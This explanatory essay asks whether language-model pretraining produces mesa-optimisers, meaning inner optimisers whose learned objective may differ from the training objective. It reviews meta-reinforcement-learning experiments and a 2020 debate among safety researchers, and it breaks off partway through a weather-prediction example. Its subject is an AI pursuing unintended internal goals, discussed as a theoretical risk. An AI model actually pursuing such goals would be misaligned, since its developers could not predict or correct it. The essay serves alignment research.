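# Does language-model pretraining produce mesa-optimisers, and does the lack of recurrence matter?

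## What a mesa-optimiser is and how the question about language models arose

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that itself performs optimisation. It searches among possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. The concept comes from AI safety research, where the concern is that a model's internal objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. A capable model might then competently pursue something its developers did not intend.

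Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text. In August of that year, Abram Demski and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed whether such training is enough to produce a mesa-optimiser. They also discussed whether it matters that GPT-3 has no recurrence, meaning no internal state that carries over from one prediction to the next.

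### Optimisers inside trained models

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as the opposite of "meta-optimiser". A meta-optimiser is one level above an optimiser and tunes it, while a mesa-optimiser is one level below, in the model that the optimiser produces. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

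Ordinary training fits that definition. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, starts with a network's random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whatever direction improves its score on some measure of performance. The procedure is the *base optimiser*, and the measure is the *base objective*. The resulting network is usually not an optimiser. An image classifier, for example, is a long fixed computation that ends in a label. But a network could in principle contain a planning algorithm, which predicts where various plans would lead and picks one. The network would then be an optimiser too, and the criterion it uses to choose between plans would be the *mesa-objective*.

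The mesa-objective is whatever criterion gave good results in training, not one that a programmer wrote, and several criteria may have given equally good results. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the agent would earn the same reward whether its objective was to reach the door or to reach something red. The two objectives would lead to different behaviour only in a maze with a blue door and some red objects.

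Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from nature. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. A plant carries out rules of growth that selection has tuned, whereas humans have brains that form goals and look for ways to reach them. People have built computers and have sometimes decided not to have children, which goes against what selection favours. Evolution here is the base optimiser and the brain is the mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny, and it fits their own definition poorly, since it is doubtful that any part of the brain holds an explicit objective function for the rest to maximise.

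The definition depends on how a system works internally, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it optimises nothing; the person who designed it did the searching. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why a definition by behaviour would not do. One network may search for good actions while another follows a collection of rules of thumb that yield the same actions on every training example. They cannot be told apart by their behaviour in training, yet they may act quite differently on new inputs, which is where the danger lies. Under this definition, nobody can establish that a model is a mesa-optimiser just by watching it perform well.

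### How a language model learns and runs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the network goes through a very large body of text and at every position assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss, the cross-entropy, is the average penalty on the tokens that actually came:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

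Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $T$ for the number of tokens. The loss is zero if the model gives every actual token a probability of one, and $\log 2$, about 0.69, if it gives each a probability of one half. A *base model* has had only this training. Chat assistants also go through *post-training*, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, but the question of 2020 was about prediction alone.

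GPT-3 is a transformer, and it makes each prediction in one *forward pass*. It converts the tokens so far into lists of numbers, passes them through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs probabilities for the next token. Within each layer, an operation called attention lets every position use information from the positions before it. After each pass, a new token is added to the text and the next pass begins.

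A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates an internal state $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, which depends on the previous state and the new input. This state can carry the results of earlier computation forward indefinitely. GPT-3 has no such state, so it derives any information about a conversation from the text in its context window.

The weights stay fixed after training. But GPT-3 did better on many tasks when its prompt, the text a user gives it, included a few examples. This is called *in-context learning*, and it reminded people of an older line of experiments.

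### A network that went on learning with frozen weights

Those experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and gradually changes to earn more of them. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a paper from Google's DeepMind laboratory, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two-armed bandits. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. The player does not know the probabilities and has to divide a limited number of pulls between finding out which lever is better and using it.

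For each episode, the experimenters drew a new pair of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and cleared the network's internal state. The network then made 100 pulls. Its inputs were its last action, the last reward and the trial number. Over 20,000 episodes, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward. The experimenters then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new episodes.

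It went on improving within each of them. The measure was cumulative regret, the expected reward that a player loses by pulling the worse lever:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the better lever's expected payment, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the lever the player chose on trial $t$. On a machine with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.5 to the regret. The frozen network had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known algorithms for this kind of problem, and more than the Gittins index, the optimal strategy here. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance, so the improvement came from the rewards it saw. The published curves average the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they show what such training can produce rather than what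 it usually produces.

A more striking variant had eleven levers and only five pulls per episode. One of the first ten levers paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount identified the good lever: a payment of 0.2 meant lever 2. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first, although it paid only 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a random choice among the others. It then used its four remaining pulls on the lever that paid 5. This strategy earns an average of 20.55 per episode, compared with 11 for trying the first ten levers in turn until finding the good one.

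Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) reported a similar result in the same month in *RL²*. On new small problems, their recurrent network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with guarantees of optimality. They described the network's weights as holding a learning algorithm, and its changing activations as holding what that algorithm has learned about the current problem.

Two years later, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the brain works this way, with the dopamine system training the prefrontal cortex until the cortex is itself a learner. In one simulation, they used a bandit task whose odds held steady in some periods and shifted in others. With its weights frozen, the network relied more on recent outcomes when the odds were shifting, as people do. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude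 higher than 0.00005, the learning rate the outer algorithm had used to adjust the weights during training.

They named three conditions for the effect:

- a recurrent network, whose inputs include its past actions and rewards;
- weights that a model-free reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts ("model-free" meaning that the algorithm does not plan with a model of its surroundings);
- a series of related tasks in place of a single one.

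Together, they wrote, these are "sufficient" for one learning algorithm to give rise to another.

GPT-3 arguably meets only the last of the three conditions, if the many kinds of text in its training data count as related tasks. But sufficient conditions need not be necessary, and reinforcement learning had already proved unnecessary. Wang and colleagues built on work from 2001 by Sepp Hochreiter and co-workers, who trained a recurrent network to predict the values of a function that changed from one episode to the next. At each step the network also received the correct answer to the previous step, and after enough training it could fit new functions with its weights fixed. Next-token prediction provides the same feedback, because the right answer to each prediction is the next piece of input, but GPT-3 plainly lacks recurrence.

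### The exchange of August 2020

Many AI safety researchers learned of the DeepMind result in mid-2020 from an online summary of an interview with Matthew Botvinick, senior author of both papers. The summary presented the inner learner as a fairly clear case of mesa-optimisation and a cause for alarm.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher trained in reinforcement learning, thought that readers were making far too much of the experiment. An agent that does not know which lever is better must base its choices on what it has seen so far, so the best policy depends on history. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so Shah thought anyone who knew the theory should have expected the result. He argued that if "mesa-optimisation" means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the experiment is next to no evidence for it, because good behaviour does not reveal which algorithm produced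 it. If the term means that a policy can adapt without gradient descent, he thought any intelligent system produced by deep reinforcement learning would qualify, and one more example should change nobody's mind. Hubinger also held that the result was not really evidence about mesa-optimisation, because it did not bear on the model's internal structure.

In the same discussion, the writer Gwern Branwen remarked that GPT-3 also keeps learning after its weights are frozen. In a post of his own, Demski asked why continued improvement with frozen weights should point to inner optimisation in a reinforcement-learning agent but not in a text predictor. He rejected as spurious the answer that predicting text sounds harmless while pursuing rewards does not, because he saw no reason to expect the learner inside a text predictor to be any less agentic. He took other possible answers more seriously but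 did not settle them: GPT-3 has no recurrence, adapting to a text may be no more than good prediction, and examples in a prompt may only indicate which familiar task the model is facing.

He also wondered why training would build a second learner inside a system that already has one. He suggested that the outer algorithm might learn too slowly or adapt too little to the situation. Hubinger's simpler explanation was that the outer algorithm can learn from an episode only after the agent has acted in it. If acting well requires learning during the episode, the model has to do that learning itself. Similarly, a language model's weights do not change while it processes a document, so any adjustment to that document's peculiarities has to happen in the activations.

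Demski originally opened his post by calling the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms significant evidence that mesa-optimisation is common in existing machine learning. He later corrected this to "only a small amount of evidence", but added that thinking about the issues had still changed his own view significantly, and that he now expected inner alignment problems, in which the mesa-objective differs from the base objective, to be frequent.

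Hubinger's reply was more definite than anything in the post. He wrote that he had long thought language modelling as a task "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers". He agreed with Demski that the lack of recurrence should not count for much if GPT-3 can do the same things without it, though he expected future language models to have more recurrence. His confidence rested on what the task demands, not on the frozen-weights result, which he dismissed as evidence.

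### Search, learning and control

Much of the disagreement came from the word "optimiser". Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, had complained a year earlier that the word is used for two different kinds of process. In *selection*, a system can generate many candidates, evaluate them, and output the best one; only the final choice counts. A chess program does this when it examines thousands of moves before playing one. In *control*, a system gets a single path through the world and steers as it goes. A thermostat senses that a room is cold and turns on the heating, without comparing possible futures. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser covers selection, or search, but excludes controllers. Demski thought this choice questionable because a plant is also a kind of controller, and it achieves complicated things with no explicit target inside it.

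A *learned learner*, which Demski called a "mesa-learner", is a separate concept: a model whose performance improves within an episode or a text while its weights stay fixed. Such a model might search, or it might only store useful information and react to it.

The DeepMind networks had certainly learned to learn, but it is less clear that they searched. In one of the 2016 tasks, the network saw two unfamiliar pictures, one of which brought a reward whenever the network chose it, and the best networks always chose correctly from the second trial on. Nevan Wichers, a commenter in the 2020 discussion, pointed out that a crude rule could do much the same by usually picking the picture that had brought the most reward recently and otherwise picking at random. The bandit tasks need somewhat more than this, but a running tally of wins and losses for each lever is enough, and keeping one doesn't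 require search. Even the clever opening move with eleven levers follows a short recipe: pull number eleven, multiply the reward by ten, and pull the lever with that number from then on. Gradient descent found this recipe, so, as with the bottle cap, all the searching may have happened beforehand.

The best behavioural evidence for search comes from the two-step task, which is used in neuroscience. The agent first chooses between two moves. Move A leads to room 1 three times in four and otherwise to room 2, and for move B the odds are reversed. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better room varies between episodes. Suppose the agent chooses A, reaches room 2 by the rarer route, and gets a reward. An agent that repeats whatever worked last will choose A again, while one that takes the layout into account will switch to B, which usually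 leads to room 2. Although a model-free algorithm had trained the network, its choices followed the second pattern, which neuroscientists conventionally read as a sign of planning with an internal model. Wang and colleagues cautioned that other interpretations are possible, and one is easy to construct. The layout was the same in every episode, so the network could have learned "after a reward by the rare route, switch" as a plain rule.

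Wang and Kurth-Nelson also looked inside their network and found that about 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the odds were. This is evidence against the crudest rules of thumb, but not evidence for search, because a good controller would need the same estimate even without searching.

Learned learning algorithms could still be harmful. Demski argued that a reinforcement-learning algorithm inside a network, unlike a thermostat, can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour that nobody has seen before. But evidence that a model learns from its context is not enough to show that it is a mesa-optimiser.

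### Two senses of "sufficient"

The claim that predicting text is *sufficient* for mesa-optimisation can mean that the task rewards it, in that a network that searches internally would predict text better than a comparable one that does not. It can also mean that gradient descent, starting from random weights, in fact arrives at such a network.

Hubinger and colleagues discussed the task separately from the base optimiser, under which they included the network's architecture. A network that searches could be the best possible solution to a task and still be unreachable by training. Gradient descent moves by small steps, and roughly speaking each step has to improve the score. An optimisation algorithm is complicated, and a large part of it may have to be in place before it does any good, so there may be no path of steady improvement to it. In chess and Go, for example, search clearly helps,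 but programmers wrote the tree search in the strongest programs of 2019 by hand and used training for the judgement of positions.

Hubinger's remark about ticking boxes was about language modelling "as a task", so it belongs with the claim that the task rewards inner optimisation. Wang and Kurth-Nelson called their conditions sufficient, meaning that training does produce the effect, and they had trained networks to prove it. But the effect was a learned learning algorithm, and their networks were recurrent. Together, the two statements do not show that GPT-3 contains a mesa-optimiser. For that, someone would have to show that gradient descent on ordinary text produces a network that searches, and that such a search fits into a transformer's fixed stack of layers.

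## The case that predicting text is enough

Hubinger never specified which conditions for mesa-optimisation he thought language modelling meets, but the likely candidates are those he and his colleagues had listed a year earlier. Some concern the task: the variety of its instances, the pressure to compress, and the need to model humans. Others concern the base optimiser: the range of algorithms the network can express, the bias of training towards simple ones, and whether gradient descent can reach a search algorithm by small steps.

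They offered these as theoretical considerations, without examples, because they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Web text is verifiably varied, but the claim that this variety leads a network to search is an inference, as is the corresponding claim for every other condition on the list.

### What web text demands

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns the game doesn't need to search. Chess is different because most games soon reach a position the player has never seen, and it is easier to work out a move for that position than to store a rule for every possible one. Hubinger and colleagues describe this using *optimisation power*, the number of times a process halves the set of candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, or ten bits. They suppose that any given level of performance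 requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them beforehand by tuning the network's rules to work for every case, or the network can supply them at run time by searching for an answer to only the current case.

Documents on the web share a language and many facts, so what a model learns from one helps it with millions of others. This makes web text unlike chess, even though it includes recipes, court judgments, computer code and quarrels between strangers, and most long passages occur only once. The argument for search depends on how much a model still has to work out after learning everything that documents have in common, which is hard to measure.

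The pressure to compress is easier to establish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-3's, there are about $10^{47}$ possible strings of ten tokens. No network can store a separate prediction for each, so it has to compute its predictions from something much shorter. A search algorithm can be a very short description of complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a model on a single long maze. If the maze has 1,000 forks with two branches each, a list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. A program that tries paths and backs out of dead ends needs only a few lines, however large the maze. Strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could therefore produce a model that solves all mazes after training on only one.

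The case for search is weaker for text than the maze example suggests. Grammar, word associations and stock phrases also describe a lot of writing compactly, and a model can use them without searching. Compression favours search mainly where the patterns in the text are themselves the result of someone's search.

The need to model humans matters because people choose words, chess moves and arguments for a purpose. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system able to reason about such choices could probably use the same machinery to make its own. Predicting a person might even require running something like human judgement, including its motives. Web text meets this condition more clearly than any other on the list, since people wrote nearly all of it.

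On AXRP, Hubinger applied the idea to language models directly. He said there are few hard and fast rules about which words come next, so a model could do well by generating several possible completions and evaluating them. People do some of this when they look for the right word, and describing that search may be the simplest way to describe what they write. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked how much AI could achieve without any task that rewards modelling other optimisers, Hubinger mentioned a proposal to confine systems to fields such as chemistry and protein folding, which contain no humans to model. Language models are at the opposite extreme, since they are trained to predict what humans write.

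Still, a model does not always need to search in order to predict a person who does. It would need some way of finding strong moves to predict a chess grandmaster's play in an unfamiliar position, but it could predict how the same grandmaster ends an email from how people usually end emails. How much web text resembles the chess position is also debatable. Hubinger himself thought mesa-optimisers less likely in this kind of training than in reinforcement learning, though not unlikely.

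### A toy model of where the optimising happens

Hubinger and colleagues turned their point about variety into a small formula. Suppose an environment has $N$ different instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. The base optimiser has $P$ bits of optimisation power to spend, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It spends $f(x)$ of them on producing a network that can supply $x$ bits of its own at run time, and it spends the remaining $P - f(x)$ on tuning the network's rules. The tuning has to cover all the instances, so each gets only one $N$th of it. The inner optimiser can devote all of its $x$ bits to whichever instance it faces. The best choice of $x$ is the one that gives each instance the most optimisation in total:

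$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

The formula does not specify $f$. For illustration, let $f(x) = x^2$, so that each additional bit of run-time search takes more training than the one before, and let $P = 10{,}000$. Setting the derivative $1 - 2x/N$ to zero gives $x = N/2$.

| Instances ($N$) | Best $x$ | Training spent on the inner optimiser | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no inner optimiser |
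|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

For 1,000 instances, the derivative would give $x = 500$, but that would take 250,000 bits, 25 times the budget. The best value within the budget is 100, which leaves no bits for tuning.

This pattern arises because a bit of training used for tuning gives each instance only $1/N$ of a bit, whereas a bit of run-time search gives every instance the model meets a full bit. Extending the inner optimiser is therefore worthwhile as long as the next bit of search takes less than $N$ bits of training. With ten instances, the inner optimiser supplies about 0.5 per cent of the total, and the network consists almost entirely of tuned rules. With 100 instances it supplies 40 per cent, and with 1,000 it supplies all of it. Hubinger and colleagues describe the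 same effect in their example of evolution, which has to spread its tuning of plants across many environments and so can give them only simple policies.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and several are especially doubtful for text. The least realistic is that each instance needs a completely different policy. If every web document counts as an instance, $N$ is enormous, but a rule of grammar learned from one document is useful in nearly all the others, so the tuning is much less diluted than the formula implies. They admit that $N$ is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at many levels. They also assume that an inner optimiser is equally hard to build whatever $N$ is, reasoning that optimisation is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. The formula also omits the limit that a network's run-time computing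 power places on $x$.

The choice of $f$ matters too. With $f(x) = x^2$, the first small amount of search takes almost no bits, so the best policy includes a little of it even in very uniform environments. Suppose instead that any inner optimiser requires a fixed 2,500 bits on top of $x^2$. Then building one is worthwhile only if $N$ is above 100, and below that the best policy consists entirely of tuned rules. A fixed requirement of this kind seems realistic, since half a search algorithm may be useless, and gradient descent might never build an inner optimiser even where one would be worthwhile.

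In this model, more training does not necessarily increase the amount of search, because the best $x$ depends on $N$ and not on $P$ until the budget runs out. Hubinger and colleagues also remarked that, for many models, developers spent far more computing power on training than on running them, which generally favoured tuned rules. That description fits language models well. On AXRP, however, Hubinger said that more computing power at either stage should make mesa-optimisers more likely. He cited *double descent*, the finding that a network's errors on new data can rise during training and then fall again if training continues well beyond the point where the network fits its training data. He took this to mean that long training selects simpler functions, and he expected search to be among them. But he acknowledged that developers generally do not train that far.

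### What gradient descent can find

A network can search only if some setting of its weights implements a search algorithm. A table that learns a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, while the shortest program for a task might well be one. GPT-3 is nothing like a table, and Hubinger thought that even a plain multilayer network could do a rudimentary search if it had enough layers to generate possibilities and then refine them. GPT-3 was also very large for its time, but greater size doesn't clearly make search more likely. A larger network can express more complicated algorithms, but it also has more room to memorise and so is under less pressure to compress.

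The best-supported condition is that training favours simple functions. Developers sometimes add an explicit penalty on complexity, and Hubinger and colleagues cite research showing that networks tend to fit simple functions even without one. The claim that search is simple in the way that matters to training has much less support. Hubinger pointed out that an optimiser is far shorter, though slower, than a lookup table that gives exactly the same answers. But weights that implement a short program are not necessarily easy for training to find. When Filan asked on AXRP in which "languages" optimisers are simple, Hubinger said he did not know how hard it would be to write one in the weights of a neural network, though he guessed that it was not very hard.

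Mesa-optimisers are also at a disadvantage because they are slow. Hubinger and colleagues expected any bias towards fast computation to work against them, and a transformer has a strict time limit because it must produce each prediction in a fixed number of layers. They also conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. In the 2020 discussion, one participant offered the counterexample of a minimal circuit that simulates another agent, and so carries out whatever search that agent does. If the counterexample holds, even a strong preference for small circuits would not rule out search when the task is to imitate someone who searches.

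The case for text is weakest on reachability, the requirement that a path of steady improvement lead to a search algorithm. Hubinger offered a speculative reply based on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which holds that a large untrained network contains a vast number of smaller sub-networks, some of which happen to be close to a useful algorithm, and that training mostly strengthens those. The number of possible sub-networks grows very quickly with the network's size, so a big enough network might contain a crude optimiser before training begins. He added that nobody understood the biases involved well enough to draw strong conclusions.

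Gwern Branwen's essay *scaling hypothesis* also starts from the idea that a network works like a collection of many sub-networks, whose average favours simple explanations. A small network with little data learns superficial patterns or memorises. Branwen argues that hard and varied enough problems can force the network into "true learning". Training on many tasks also gives a network informed expectations about new tasks, so it can learn them from far fewer examples. Branwen describes this as *amortised Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference revises prior expectations in the light of evidence, and amortising it means doing the hard work during training, so that the network can later produce a revised estimate in one quick computation.

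This is a good argument that rich data should produce models that have learned how to learn, and GPT-3's improvement with examples in its prompt fits it well. It is a much weaker argument for mesa-optimisers. A network that has amortised its inference can answer without searching, because training has already done most of the computation.

### Learning that has to happen before the answer

In the 2020 discussion, Hubinger gave a more exact form of his timing argument, which does not depend on how simple search is. Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy for a task, and suppose that every reasonably efficient algorithm that comes close to $\pi^*$ must perform some operation $g$. Then a model that comes close to $\pi^*$ must perform $g$ too. Training cannot perform $g$ for the model, because the weights change only after the model has answered.

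For example, a document might introduce an invented card game in which red cards count double and the lowest total wins, then describe a hand and begin a sentence about who won. Training can have taught the model about card games, addition and how people write up results, but not who won this hand. To predict the next word well, the model has to combine the rules with the cards while it is running. Similarly, if a story's heroine has an unusual name, the model has to pick it up from the text because the weights contain no record of it.

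The chief objection to this argument came from Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he objected that the timing of updates was not the fundamental reason reinforcement-learning agents learn to learn. He suspected that a recurrent agent would still come to learn within each episode even if a developer updated its weights after every observation. Hubinger replied that even then the training algorithm cannot learn from an action until the agent has taken it and received the reward.

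Mikulik accepted that point but thought it explained too little. A weight update between steps could in principle carry over anything the agent itself carries from one step to the next. So if the timing argument were the real explanation, all the relevant learning would have to happen within a single step, in one forward pass. Mikulik did not find this plausible and was reluctant to call such a brief computation "learning", since the word suggests a change that lasts. Mikulik's preferred explanation was that gradient updates are a clumsy way to keep track of what happens during an episode. They make small local changes to the weights, and the weights that represent "the left lever gave a reward seven times out of ten" may not be close to the weights that represent six out of nine. A network's activations can change from one to the other immediately.

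Hubinger then gave language modelling as an example of a task that requires learning within a single step, because a model has to learn from the prompt what a person is trying to do in order to predict what they will write next. Mikulik conceded that a language model certainly has to learn in the everyday sense of the word, especially if it does something as impressive as finding new proofs from mathematical definitions it has never seen. But Mikulik thought it was not clear in advance whether a task that requires this kind of learning also requires an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm.

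The concession is well founded, because the weights stay fixed within a document and pretraining therefore lacks the frequent updates that Mikulik imagined. But the operation $g$ can be almost anything. Predicting the heroine's name takes little more than copying, the card game takes some arithmetic and a comparison of totals, and a new proof might require a search. The timing argument shows that a good predictor of text has to work things out from the prompt, but not that it does so by optimising.

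### Looking ahead for a rhyme

John Maxwell, another participant in these online discussions, argued for a specific kind of search. A program that always writes the most probable next word can run into a dead end. Maxwell's example is a poem about cheese that begins "Mozzarella is white / So you can see it at night". The third line starts "Cheddar is", and the most likely next word is "orange", which is notoriously hard to rhyme.

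*Beam search* is a standard way round this problem. The program keeps a fixed number of partial continuations, say five. It extends each by one word in many ways, multiplies the word probabilities in each result, keeps the five results with the highest products, and repeats. A word that looks good at first drops out if nothing probable can follow it.

Beam search is normally a separate procedure that a programmer runs on top of a finished model. Maxwell suggested that training could push a model towards doing something similar internally. Suppose the poem is in the training data, and its third line actually ends in "marigold", which the poet rhymes with "too old". Maxwell compared an ordinary language model with a predictor that runs a beam search using that model, identifies which words the surviving continuations begin with, and averages the result with the model's original prediction.

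An example with invented numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose "orange" and "marigold" are the only candidates, and the ordinary model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. After "marigold", a few natural fourth lines are available, and the ones the beam search keeps have a combined probability of 0.7. After "orange", the model has no obvious continuation, so it spreads its probability thinly over many awkward lines, and the ones the beam search keeps have a combined probability of only 0.1.

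| | "orange" | "marigold" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model's probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Combined probability of the fourth lines kept | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Product, rescaled to add up to one | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average of the first and fourth rows | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The ordinary model gives "orange" more than twice the probability of "marigold", while the predictor that looks ahead gives "marigold" a slightly higher probability than "orange". The next word is "marigold", so the loss on it is $-\log 0.3$, about 1.20, for the ordinary model and $-\log 0.525$, about 0.64, for the predictor that looks ahead. Gradient descent would also raise the ordinary model's probability for "marigold", and Maxwell concluded that it would shift the weights towards the kind of computation that makes such predictions.

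Looking ahead helps because the poet had thought ahead and the ordinary model's first guess did not account for this. A model that had already taken the rhyme into account would gain nothing from looking ahead, and the main objections to Maxwell's argument start from this point. Maxwell also conceded that it might be easier for a model to learn which words are easy to rhyme. That rule would raise the probability of "marigold" just as well without any search, and the gradient from this one poem would favour either solution.

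Maxwell was also unsure how often look-ahead would help. One commenter thought it would help very often, for example in choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word, but suspected that models manage this with concepts that span several words rather than with beam search. Maxwell proposed building the look-ahead predictor out of GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, and testing whether it gives real text a higher probability than GPT-2 does by itself. GPT-2 seemed the better choice because GPT-3 might already be looking ahead.

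Maxwell also thought beam search was an unusually easy optimisation algorithm for a transformer to learn. Most improve a single candidate over many sequential steps, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do. Beam search needs fewer sequential steps because it can consider many candidates in parallel. Attention already selects the items from the previous layer that score highly on some criterion, processes them and passes on the results, which sounded to Maxwell much like beam search. The number of layers would still limit how far ahead a model could look.

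Maxwell worried less about the poetry than about the other uses a model might find for the same mechanism. The training data might include chess problems of the form "black to move and win in six turns". A model that had learned to look ahead could search for sequences of moves in which black wins even though white plays well, which would help it predict the printed solution. Maxwell called this spontaneous internal planning. Look-ahead would only need to reduce the loss during part of training, because the model could develop it then and use it for other things later. The optimisation need not resemble beam search, either. To better predict a text about a newly discovered animal, a model might try to work out what the animal is like, and it might use a quite different search algorithm to do so.

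A single general-purpose search also takes fewer parameters than a separate search for every kind of writing, so compression would favour reusing one. GPT-3 could keep track of a plot but could not plan ahead to a satisfying ending. Maxwell expected GPT-4 either to have the same weakness or to develop look-ahead general enough for many writing tasks. Maxwell feared that a model with such general look-ahead might start planning in areas nobody had anticipated, or search for ideas that score highly on some quality that tends to go with harm.

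## The case that it yields only a good predictor

A good predictor of text has to adapt to the document it is given, and may sometimes have to prepare for later words. The sceptics of 2020 accepted this but denied that it requires an optimiser, since adapting and anticipating are part of predicting well.

### Why a good policy looks as if it learns

Shah objected that any good policy in the bandit experiments has to depend on history. The same objection applies wherever there is *partial observability*, meaning that an agent cannot see everything relevant to its choice. A network that plays the video game Pong uses the ball's position to choose how to move the paddle, and Shah saw no difference in kind between that and a network that keeps track of which lever has been giving rewards.

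In the bandit task, every payout probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely, so a lever's expected payment after $w$ wins in $n$ pulls is $(w+1)/(n+2)$. That is 0.5 for an untried lever and about 0.67 after seven wins in ten pulls. The estimate tends to improve with more pulls, although the formula stays the same. A network that had learned only this formula and a sensible rule for when to try the other lever would therefore get better within each episode without any search.

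Bayes' theorem shows how little the improvement says about the algorithm. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the weights encode a search, $R$ the hypothesis that they encode rules without search, and $E$ the observation that the network improves within an episode:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(R)}$$

Training tends to find good policies, and any good policy for this task improves within an episode, so $E$ is about equally likely under both hypotheses and barely changes the odds. This is why Shah called the experiment "~zero evidence" for search. He was happy to describe the result as a learned learning algorithm but objected to people changing their minds because of it.

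The same reasoning applies to GPT-3, which has to infer from the text who is writing and why. But this doesn't show that GPT-3 contains no search. It doesn't change the prior odds $P(S)/P(R)$, and Hubinger's arguments about compression and the modelling of humans were about those odds.

Adam Scholl, who had written the online summary that started the discussion, was not persuaded. Scholl asked why, if the result followed from basic theory, it had surprised researchers who had published on machine learning. Shah admitted that this counted against his claim that the result was obvious, but noted that the paper addressed neuroscientists, who might find it new. Scholl also found it hard to imagine how the *RL²* network could navigate mazes quickly and reliably without something that deserved to be called search. Finally, if the human prefrontal cortex becomes a learner in the way the DeepMind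 group proposed, and the cortex does search, then larger networks with similar training might also come to search, even if the small ones did not.

The maze is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent can explore a maze physically by following a wall and remembering where the exit was, without comparing routes internally. The argument from the brain is better, but it depends on an unproven theory of the cortex and concerns recurrent networks that learn from rewards, not predictors of text.

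Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search almost everywhere. Shah replied that no experiment could make mesa-optimisers seem more likely under so broad a definition. Hubinger had privately reached the same view of the evidence before Shah wrote, and did not think the behaviour was new. Scholl wondered how this fitted with the 2019 paper, in which Hubinger and his co-authors had called the DeepMind and *RL²* experiments the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers. The two judgements are compatible, because the closest experiments may still be far from producing one.

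### From a rule about rain to a general learner

Demski constructed an example of the sceptical explanation in which a system predicts the weather, and he made the weather more complicated one step at a time. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

If most days are sunny and rainy days always come in pairs, a system that has just seen a rainy day follow a sunny one will predict a second rainy day, but nobody would call this learning from experience.

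In the next example, rainy spells vary in length. Rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.7 and a sunny day with probability 0.1. Demski jokingly called the result "One-shot learning!", since a single rainy day raises the predicted chance of rain from 0.1 to 0.7.

If rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted, the probability of another rainy day after $k$ rainy days might be $(k+1)/(k+2)$. A frozen system that predicts with this formula has a loss on one more rainy day of 0.41 after one day of rain, 0.22 after three and 0.10 after nine. On a graph, it would seem to be getting better at a "rainy-day task" with practice, although it applies the same formula every time.

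Finally, the patterns themselves drift. In some periods sun and rain alternate. In others long spells become more likely to end, or the weather repeats a cycle such as rain, rain, sun. A good predictor now has to work out which pattern currently holds. With $K$ known patterns, it can do so by weighting each pattern's forecast by how well that pattern fits the days so far:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\; p(x_{t+1} \mid k, x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

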